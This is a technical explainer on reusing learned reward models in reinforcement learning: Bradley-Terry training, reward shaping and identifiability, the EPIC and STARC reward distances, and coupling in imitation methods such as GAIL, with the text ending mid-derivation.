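# Reusing learned reward models for evaluation, best-of-N reranking and transfer

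## What a reward model is and what it can be used for

A reward model is a function, learned from data, that gives a piece of behaviour a numerical score for how good it is. The behaviour may be a chatbot's answer, a robot's attempt to fold a towel or a car's path through traffic. Reward models come from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down as a formula. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even inserting a peg into a hole, judged from camera pixels, requires a non-trivial reward function.

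Developers usually fit a reward model to train one particular system, but the model has other uses if it can run on its own. A *standalone reward model* is a learned scoring function that anyone can call on any behaviour, without the system or the training loop that produced it.

### Reward, return and value

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the vocabulary of RL with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, say 65°F. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next; here they describe how fast the room warms and cools, which is physics and outside the thermostat's control. The *reward* is 1 when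 the temperature lies within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy acting under given dynamics produces a *trajectory* of states and actions, and the trajectory's *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\big]$$

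where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the average runs over the trajectories that the policy $\pi$ produces.

The *value* of a state is the return that a given policy can expect from that state onward. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following the policy, minus the value of the state. An invented example shows how both differ from reward. The heater adds one degree per step, the room loses one degree per step when the heater is off, and the return covers ten temperature readings with no discounting. Starting from 65°F, the policy "on below 70°F" produces the readings 65, 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 69, 70, 69, 70, for a return of 7. A policy that never turns the heater on gets 0. The value of 65°F therefore depends on the policy, while its reward is 0 in both cases. If the heater stays off for the first step and the "on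 below 70°F" policy then takes over, the return drops from 7 to 5, so "off" has an advantage of −2. With a heater half as strong, the value of 65°F under that policy falls to 4, although the reward function is unchanged.

A value function predicts how much reward one policy will earn in one environment. According to Lambert's textbook, its training targets usually come from the current policy's own attempts, so they change as the policy changes. A reward function is a standard that can be applied to any policy, which is the main reason to expect it to be reusable. The explainer *Learning from humans* in The Gradient quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who ranked rewards above policies as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" way to define a task.

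### Where learned rewards come from

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one or put a number on it. In one example from Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), whose statistical survey is also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model names Jacob Zuma, another names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user prefers the second answer. To turn such choices into a reward, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

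$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model $r_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, learns by minimising the average over all labelled pairs of

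$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a small component that returns a single number. The training loss is about 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the other response, and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so an answer that scores 3 on one question is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. The basic model also assumes that all annotators share one underlying reward, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring their disagreements can bias the estimate.

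Other tasks are easier to demonstrate than to judge. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour assumed to be good under it. Gleave and Toyer give walking and driving as natural cases, and mention that carmakers can collect driving demonstrations cheaply from their customers. In the form of IRL they describe, the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, so that the method can treat occasional slips as noise. The simplest reward of this kind is a weighted sum of features of the situation. Fitting it is a loop:

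1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Compare how often each feature turns up in that policy's trajectories and in the demonstrations.
3. Raise the weights of features that the demonstrators collect more of, lower the weights of those they collect less of, and start again.

Fitting a reward function therefore involves a policy from the start. Many different reward functions can also make the same behaviour optimal, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) already treated as a key issue. For example, we can't tell from a log of someone keeping a room near 70°F whether 60°F is worse than 80°F.

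Labels of success or progress are a third kind of data. Solutions to maths problems, marked right or wrong, can train an *outcome reward model*, which predicts at each token whether the final answer will be correct. Marks on individual reasoning steps train a *process reward model*. For robots, a common label is progress, where frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames gets the target $t/T$. This target is somewhat like a value function, since it records how far along the demonstrator was at the demonstrator's own pace. It has no clear meaning for a failed attempt, in which the arm may approach the object, drop it and go back.

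Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) addressed the second difficulty in *Robometer*, a reward model for robot manipulation, by combining labels with comparisons. The model takes a video and an instruction and predicts progress and success frame by frame. During training it also predicts which of two videos better completes the task, so a failed attempt can serve as the worse half of a pair without any progress label. The training set has more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms. The team tested three versions on new recordings from three institutions, measuring how well each ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect order). The version trained with progress labels alone scored 0.31, adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and also adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The three versions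 scored almost the same (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94) on a check of whether predicted progress rises steadily through successful videos, so testing only on successes would have missed most of the difference between them.

### Training a policy on a learned reward

Language-model training simplifies the RL picture. The prompt is the state and the whole response is one action, and since the response normally does not determine the next prompt, dynamics drop out. The standard objective, for each prompt $x$, is

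$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty for departing from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the reward model's training data. Without it, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

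This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$, the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation in *EXACT* (2026) takes a few lines. Differentiate the objective with respect to each probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that they sum to one, and set the result to zero:

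$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Hence $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating gives the formula, and because the objective is strictly concave the solution is unique.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The optimal policy gives B 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 86% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

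*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to control theory in 2005 and 2007 and to maximum-entropy RL in 2010, and finds that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) rewrites the objective as $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$, so maximising it amounts to matching $\pi^*$. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the best achievable value for the prompt, and *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates it by sampling from the reference policy. In the example with $\beta = 1$, it is 0.16. Changing the reference policy to an even split raises it to 0.62 without changing either reward, so value again depends on a policy, unlike reward.

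Given $\pi^*$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$, one can also solve the formula for the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. A reward defined only by such a calculation from a policy or a value function is called an *implicit reward*.

### Uses of a standalone reward model

| Use | What the model scores | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original policy | Behaviour the policy produces during training | Which behaviour to make more probable |
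| Best-of-N reranking | N samples from a policy for one prompt | Which sample to return |
| Comparing policies | Outputs of several policies on the same tasks | Which policy to deploy or develop |
| Filtering data | Stored responses or trajectories from any source | Which ones to keep for training |
| Detecting failures | One attempt, during or after the event | Whether to stop, reset or call a person |
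| Training a different policy | Behaviour of a policy with no part in fitting the reward | Which behaviour to make more probable in that policy |

These uses place different demands on a reward model. Reranking needs only the right order among responses to one prompt, which pairwise comparisons supply directly. Comparing two policies on the same prompts needs little more, because a constant added to every score for a prompt shifts both averages equally. Using a single cut-off across many tasks, for filtering or raising an alarm, requires scores that mean the same thing on every task. Training is probably the most demanding use, since the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the reward model overrates.

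Robometer is a good test case because Liang and colleagues fitted it to recordings, outside any policy's training loop, and then used it for several of these jobs without changing it. As the reward for training an existing robot policy, it raised success on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward, a rival reward model, the same policy reached 55%. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. Each percentage is based on 20 trials, so the first gap is 17 successes against 11 and could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the second gap. The team traced RoboReward's lower success rates to top scores it gave for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

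For filtering, Robometer selected the 100 clips most relevant to an instruction from unannotated recordings of a two-armed robot. Policies trained on those clips succeeded, on average, 4.5 times as often as policies trained on clips chosen by the best alternative method. The alternatives often found clips of the right task, but more of their clips showed failed or clumsy attempts. For failure detection, Robometer scored 100 attempts, 70 of them failures, across seven tasks. Its average F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. On towel folding its F1 was only 0.58, which is low for an alarm that runs unsupervised.

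### Coupling

Many learned rewards are *coupled*, meaning that the fitted reward depends on the current policy, the environment's dynamics, or the equation of one RL formulation.

In adversarial imitation methods, the reward depends on the policy being trained. These methods train a *discriminator*, a classifier that distinguishes expert behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and use its output as the reward. In one such method, adversarial IRL, the policy's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$ is $f(s,a,s') - \log\pi(a\mid s)$ (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). Here $f$ is a learned score and $\pi$ is the current policy, so the reward for the same step changes when the policy changes.

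Keeping only $f$ still leaves a score that depends on the dynamics of the training environment. Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly, $f$ equals the expert's advantage, in a version that includes the bonus for randomness. The advantage includes what an action leads to later under those dynamics. For the thermostat, the learned score would depend on the heater's strength, so it would be wrong for a weaker heater. Turning the advantage back into a reward requires further assumptions.

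Implicit rewards depend on an equation. IQ-Learn, an imitation method, computes its reward from a value function, using the equation that links a state's value to the values of the states after it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the closed form above with a particular $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$, so someone who has the trained policy but not the reference policy cannot compute the reward.

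The formula for a Bradley-Terry reward model contains none of these terms. The model may still misjudge a new policy whose answers are unlike any in its training comparisons, but this is an ordinary gap in the data that more varied comparisons can narrow. Coupling, by contrast, comes from what the fitted function represents, so collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it.

There is still a good argument for learning the reward and the policy together. In the method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, people compare segments of the agent's behaviour while the agent is learning, so the reward predictor keeps getting data about situations the policy actually reaches. A *frozen reward*, whose parameters stay fixed, gets no such correction, and Liang and colleagues note that deployed reward models often face trajectories far from their training data, such as the failures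 a robot produces while exploring. Learning the two together may have no disadvantage if the policy will only be used in the setting where it was trained. It is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to use the reward for something else, though how much of one may differ between reranking and training a new robot. We therefore need to establish which of the six uses still work when the reward was learned as part of a single algorithm.

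## What the data leave undetermined in a learned reward

A set of comparisons or demonstrations usually fits many reward functions equally well, and more data of the same kind does not narrow the choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a test for when this matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that would have produced the same data leads to the same result in that use. Otherwise, even a perfect fit to the data does not guarantee the right result. A learned reward can therefore be good enough for reranking answers but not for training a new robot.

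### Scale

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number $c > 0$. All returns become $c$ times as large, so the best policy stays the same. Demonstrations by a perfect expert therefore cannot determine $c$. Neither can comparisons by an annotator who never errs, because the annotator makes the same choice whether one option is slightly better or far better.

Annotators' errors help determine the scale of a learned reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators pick the worse answer less often when the reward gap between the two answers is larger, so their error rate indicates the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, such noisy comparisons carry strictly more information than error-free ones. But the scale is right only if annotators err as often as the model assumes. If they err less often, the learned gaps will be too large.

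The reward's scale matters when training includes a KL penalty, since the optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$. Multiplying the rewards by 4 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 4.

### A separate constant for each prompt

Bradley-Terry training also leaves a constant for each prompt undetermined, because $r(x,y) + C(x)$ fits the comparisons as well as $r(x,y)$ does for any function $C$ of the prompt alone. This causes problems when combining reward models. A cautious developer might score each answer with five models and keep the lowest score, but if each model has its own $C(x)$, the minimum depends mostly on which model has the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) therefore adds a small penalty to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This makes scores comparable across models but not across prompts, because the penalty pulls the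 scores for two excellent answers and for two terrible ones towards the same sum.

Comparisons between answers to *different* prompts would constrain the constants, since $C(x_1) - C(x_2)$ then enters the predicted probability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons and argues that they can improve annotation quality, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward. Annotators would still need a clear standard for comparing different kinds of answers, such as a good poem and a good proof.

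### Potential-based shaping

Tasks with several steps leave more room for ambiguity. The relevant theory grew out of attempts to speed up learning with extra rewards, which can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal but subtracts nothing extra for steps away from it. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain a point per round trip forever by riding back and forth. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when their agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

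Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the kind of bonus that avoids this. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting and potentials that rise by 3 per step towards the goal, the bicycle loses on the way back exactly what it gained on the way out. More generally, the added terms along a trajectory $s_0, \dots, s_T$ sum to

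$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If terminal states have potential 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In an endless task with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials, the factor $\gamma^T$ removes the last term instead. What is left depends on where the trajectory starts and not on what the policy does, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

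This proof does not use the dynamics, so it holds in any environment, provided that $s'$ is the state the step actually reached. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling can make a worse policy look best.

The prompt constant is a special case of potential shaping. The prompt $x$ is the starting state and the response ends the episode, so shaping with terminal potential 0 adds the same amount, $-\Phi(x)$, to the reward of every response to $x$.

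Whether shaping remains undetermined depends on the data. Kang shows that, for an expert who maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, two rewards over states and actions explain the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a shaping term averaged over the possible next states. Comparisons of short clips are more informative. If annotators compare clips of all lengths, with different beginnings and ends, shaping changes the clips' returns and hence the predicted choices. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind, with Bradley-Terry noise, determine the reward of every transition that the dynamics allow. If annotators see only complete trajectories from the usual starting states, their comparisons again leave shaping undetermined, as long as the shaping potential is the same in all starting states.

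### Exchanging two actions

This undiscounted example shows how shaping can become harmful. From state $s_0$, action *a* leads to $s_1$, and the episode then ends with reward 1. Action *b* leads to $s_2$, and the episode then ends with reward 0.9. The potential $\Phi$ is 5 at $s_1$ and 0 at every other state, including terminal states.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
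| $s_0$, action *a*, to $s_1$ | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| $s_0$, action *b*, to $s_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1$ to the end | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| $s_2$ to the end | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Action *a* earns 5 − 4 = 1 in total and *b* earns 0.9, so the shaped reward picks *a*, correctly.

Suppose the learned reward stores these numbers by state and action only, and the effects of the two actions are then swapped. Action *a* now leads to $s_2$ and *b* leads to $s_1$, so *b* is the better choice. The table still assigns 5 to *a* and then 0.9 at $s_2$, a total of 5.9. It assigns 0 to *b* and then −4. A policy trained on the table chooses *a*, which scores 9.9 points higher there, while a policy trained on the original reward would choose *b*.

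Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) explain the mechanism in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. In a deterministic environment the next state is a function $T(s,a)$, so a reward over states and actions can contain the term $\gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$. The score then depends on the old dynamics $T$, but this can't be seen from the score's values. A score that took the next state as an input and applied the shaping formula correctly to it would give the 5 points for arriving at $s_1$ by either action. The totals after the exchange would be 1 for *b* and 0.9 for *a*.

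Adding the next state as an input creates another ambiguity, however. Skalse and colleagues define *S′-redistribution* as any change to the rewards of the possible next states that keeps their average the same for each state and action under the current dynamics. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0. If the action later leads only to the second state, the first version gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. Redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that cannot currently happen. For example, the stored table gives a reward of 5 for going from $s_0$ to $s_2$ by action *a*, where the correct shaped reward is 0, and this made no difference while that transition was impossible.

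This severely affects transfer because, whenever the outcome probabilities for a state and action change, one can choose any average value and find a reward that has it under the new dynamics but is equivalent under the old ones. Learning algorithms probably avoid the most extreme of these rewards because they favour simple functions, but the data do not rule them out.

Extra assumptions can determine what the data leave open. Kang describes one from econometrics, which treats the reward of one action in each state as known. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the action is engine replacement, whose cost is part of the model. Given the dynamics and the discount factor, the expert's behaviour then determines all other rewards. If the assumed value is wrong, the recovered reward still explains the behaviour, but it differs from the true reward by a shaping term computed with the old dynamics.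 Using demonstrations from several environments, or restricting the reward to depend on the state alone, can also help under further conditions.

### Which ambiguities matter for which uses

In all rows of this table but the last, the dynamics are the ones under which the reward was learned.

| Use | Positive scaling | Constant per prompt | Potential-based shaping | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
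| Best-of-N reranking | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless for complete trajectories from one start | Harmful if outcomes are random |
| Comparing policies | Harmless for the ranking | Harmless on the same prompts | Harmless for complete trajectories from the same starts | Harmless on average |
| One cut-off for all prompts | Harmful unless the cut-off is rescaled | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful if outcomes are random |
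| Training, same dynamics | Changes the effect of a KL penalty | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Training, new dynamics | Changes the effect of a KL penalty | Harmless | Harmless only if the score uses the actual next state | Harmful |

**Reranking** depends only on the order among candidates for one prompt, so scaling the reward or adding a shared constant doesn't affect it. Shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from the score of every complete trajectory, but an unfinished trajectory's score also includes the potential of its last state. In the example, moving the 5 points of potential from $s_1$ to $s_2$ would put *b* ahead after one step. Redistribution preserves average rewards, but a reranker scores single outcomes. If an action's two equally likely results have rewards of 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 1, the reranker will rank an attempt that got the 2 higher than one that got the 0.

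**Comparing policies** means comparing their average rewards. Scaling the reward changes the size of the lead but not which policy leads, so a two-point lead can't be interpreted without knowing the scale. Starting potentials and prompt constants cancel if the policies face the same starting states or prompts equally often; otherwise they can decide the result. Redistribution cancels out over enough attempts. Comparing policies requires more than the correct order of outcomes, which is enough for reranking. Suppose one policy always scores 1 and another scores 0 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 keeps every outcome in order but lowers the second policy's average to 0.75, below the first's.

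Which answers pass **a single cut-off** depends on the absolute level of the scores. Doubling all scores lets more answers past a cut-off of 2, but doubling the cut-off or keeping a fixed share of answers corrects this. Prompt constants are harder to correct, since adding 3 points to every score for one prompt can move all its answers past the cut-off. Shaping can similarly shift the scores of trajectories by amounts that depend on their starting states, and redistribution can move individual attempts across the cut-off.

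Reward models learn better levels than this suggests. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six reward models each select the top-scoring 30% of all answers to 378 prompts, with four answers per prompt. People had rated the answers' helpfulness from 0 to 4. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and the models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This kept the order of answers within every prompt but lowered the average rating of all six models' selections, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

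The original levels therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good answers, even in the three models trained on pairwise preferences, although such training does not constrain the levels. This information presumably comes from pretraining and from how networks generalise between prompts, so a developer cannot rely on it.

Training on the levels directly works better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, adding this target raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.12 points. The model without it ordered answers within a prompt slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. It would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt, even though it was worse for filtering.

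Most of the ambiguity in a learned reward does not affect training under the same dynamics. Scaling the reward does not change the best policy unless there is a KL penalty, in which case it acts like a change of $\beta$. Adding a prompt constant $C(x)$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(C(x)/\beta)$, so the factor cancels. Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, and redistribution leaves expected return unchanged.

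When a policy is **trained under new dynamics**, scaling the reward is still harmless, and so is adding a constant that the policy receives whatever it does. Shaping is also harmless if the score applies the formula to the state actually reached, but it is harmful if the old next state is built into the score, as in the exchanged-actions example. Redistribution is harmful because it preserved the average reward only under the old transition probabilities.

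### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and observe the policy's behavior. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that training takes a lot of compute and that a good reward may look bad because the training failed. A bad reward may also look good. If the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B, the policy still goes to A and its behavior doesn't reveal the mistake. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst option.

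One alternative that takes little compute is to check whether two rewards rank a set of recorded trajectories alike. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures this on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it because training policies for its long tasks would take too much compute. The method introduced in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) scored 0.72 against the true reward on a simulated walking task. On a running task it scored 0.60, while an older method, PEBBLE, scored 0.88. Shaping can change these rankings because it shifts the returns of trajectories from different starting states by different amounts. Gleave and colleagues showed that, for a similar measure based on the correlation of returns, shaping two rewards can move the distance between them to 0 or to 1.

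#### EPIC

The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes shaping. It replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. If shaping has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to $R$, the second term removes $\gamma\Phi(s')$, the third gives back $\Phi(s)$, and the averages of $\Phi$ over random states cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so these drop out too. The result runs from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1, for opposite ones.

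A small distance limits the *regret*, the return lost under one reward by following the best policy for the other. The bound is

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward and $K$ measures how well the sample covers the transitions that the two best policies make. It applies to any dynamics with the same states and actions, which makes EPIC attractive for judging transfer. It is also loose. Returns can never differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For a reward whose typical size is near that maximum, the bound rules nothing out until the distance is below 1/8, even with perfect coverage ($K = 1$). With uniform coverage of 100 states and 4 actions, $K$ can be as high as 40,000.

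In experiments, EPIC was more informative than its bound. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze and trained new policies in it and in a second maze with the wall moved. A reward fitted to reward labels and another fitted to preferences had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, measured on random behaviour in the first maze. Policies trained on them in the second maze got returns of −6.3 and −5.0, similar to the −6.6 from training on the true reward. Two rewards learned by adversarial IRL had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them got returns of −22.7 and −29.0.

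The team also designed a reward to get a misleadingly low distance. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance was only 0.02 on random behaviour and practically zero on expert behaviour, yet policies trained on it failed badly. Mixing random and expert behaviour raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture sometimes got past the wall and then wandered towards that spot.

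EPIC gets broad coverage by drawing $S$ and $S'$ independently, but this means evaluating the reward on transitions that no action could produce. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that such transitions never appear in training, so a learned reward can be inaccurate on them. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws next states from the environment's dynamics.

#### STARC

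Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and remove redistribution as well as shaping and scale. One version of their method picks any fixed policy $\pi$, computes its value function $V^\pi$ under the reward $R$, and replaces the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where the average runs over the next states that the dynamics produce. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment.

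STARC comes with guarantees in both directions. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for expected return under the two rewards. Whenever the second reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. A small distance therefore means that switching to a policy the second reward prefers can lose only a small share of the return at stake. There is also a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch really does lose a lot. EPIC has neither property. Its bound compares the loss with the size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same. It can also report a positive distance between two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment.

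The tradeoff for these guarantees is that STARC depends on the dynamics. In the exchanged-actions example, the stored table has a STARC distance of zero from the original reward before the exchange and the largest possible distance after it. EPIC already gives a distance of 0.88 before the exchange, using the formula above with both actions and all four states (counting the end) weighted equally. That is a useful warning if the actions might be exchanged, but a false alarm otherwise. STARC is the better choice for reuse in a known environment, including a new one that can be sampled. EPIC makes more sense when the future dynamics are unknown.

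On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC. The distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. They suspect that noise always increases the estimate. The estimated distances were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but using 0.90 in the regret bound would lead someone to reject a perfect reward.

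Both distances also need a trustworthy reward to compare with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them for offline tests on data with known true rewards. When the true rewards are unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and placing more trust in those that agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share training data, since they may then assign the same wrong rewards where the data don't determine them.

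## How imitation methods tie a reward to a policy and an equation

Imitation learning trains a policy to behave like an expert, using recordings of what the expert did. Several imitation methods fit a reward in the same process, and there is an argument that such a reward is useless afterwards:

1. The fitted reward depends on something other than the task: the current policy, the environment's dynamics or the equation of one RL formulation.
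2. When that other thing changes, the reward ranks behaviour differently.
3. Reusing the reward changes that other thing.
4. Nobody can remove the dependence after training.

Therefore, tying a learned reward to a policy and an equation prevents its reuse. Two standard methods, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and IQ-Learn, satisfy premise 1, but the other premises hold only for some uses.

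### GAIL: a score relative to the current policy

Older IRL methods solved a full RL problem every time they adjusted the reward, although many of their users only wanted the resulting policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, therefore looked for a way to get the policy directly. Their method compares *occupancies*. The occupancy $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted, and $\rho_E$ is the same quantity for the expert. The objective is

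$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where the discriminator's output $D(s,a)$ is its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert, $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness) and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon's own $D$ is the probability that the pair came from the policy, so $D$ and $1-D$ change places in their formulas. Training repeats three steps: run the current policy, adjust $D$ to separate its behaviour from the expert's, and take one limited RL step that makes expert-like pairs more frequent.

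For a fixed policy, we can work out the best discriminator one pair at a time. Each pair contributes $\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative $\rho_E/D - \rho_\pi/(1-D)$ to zero gives

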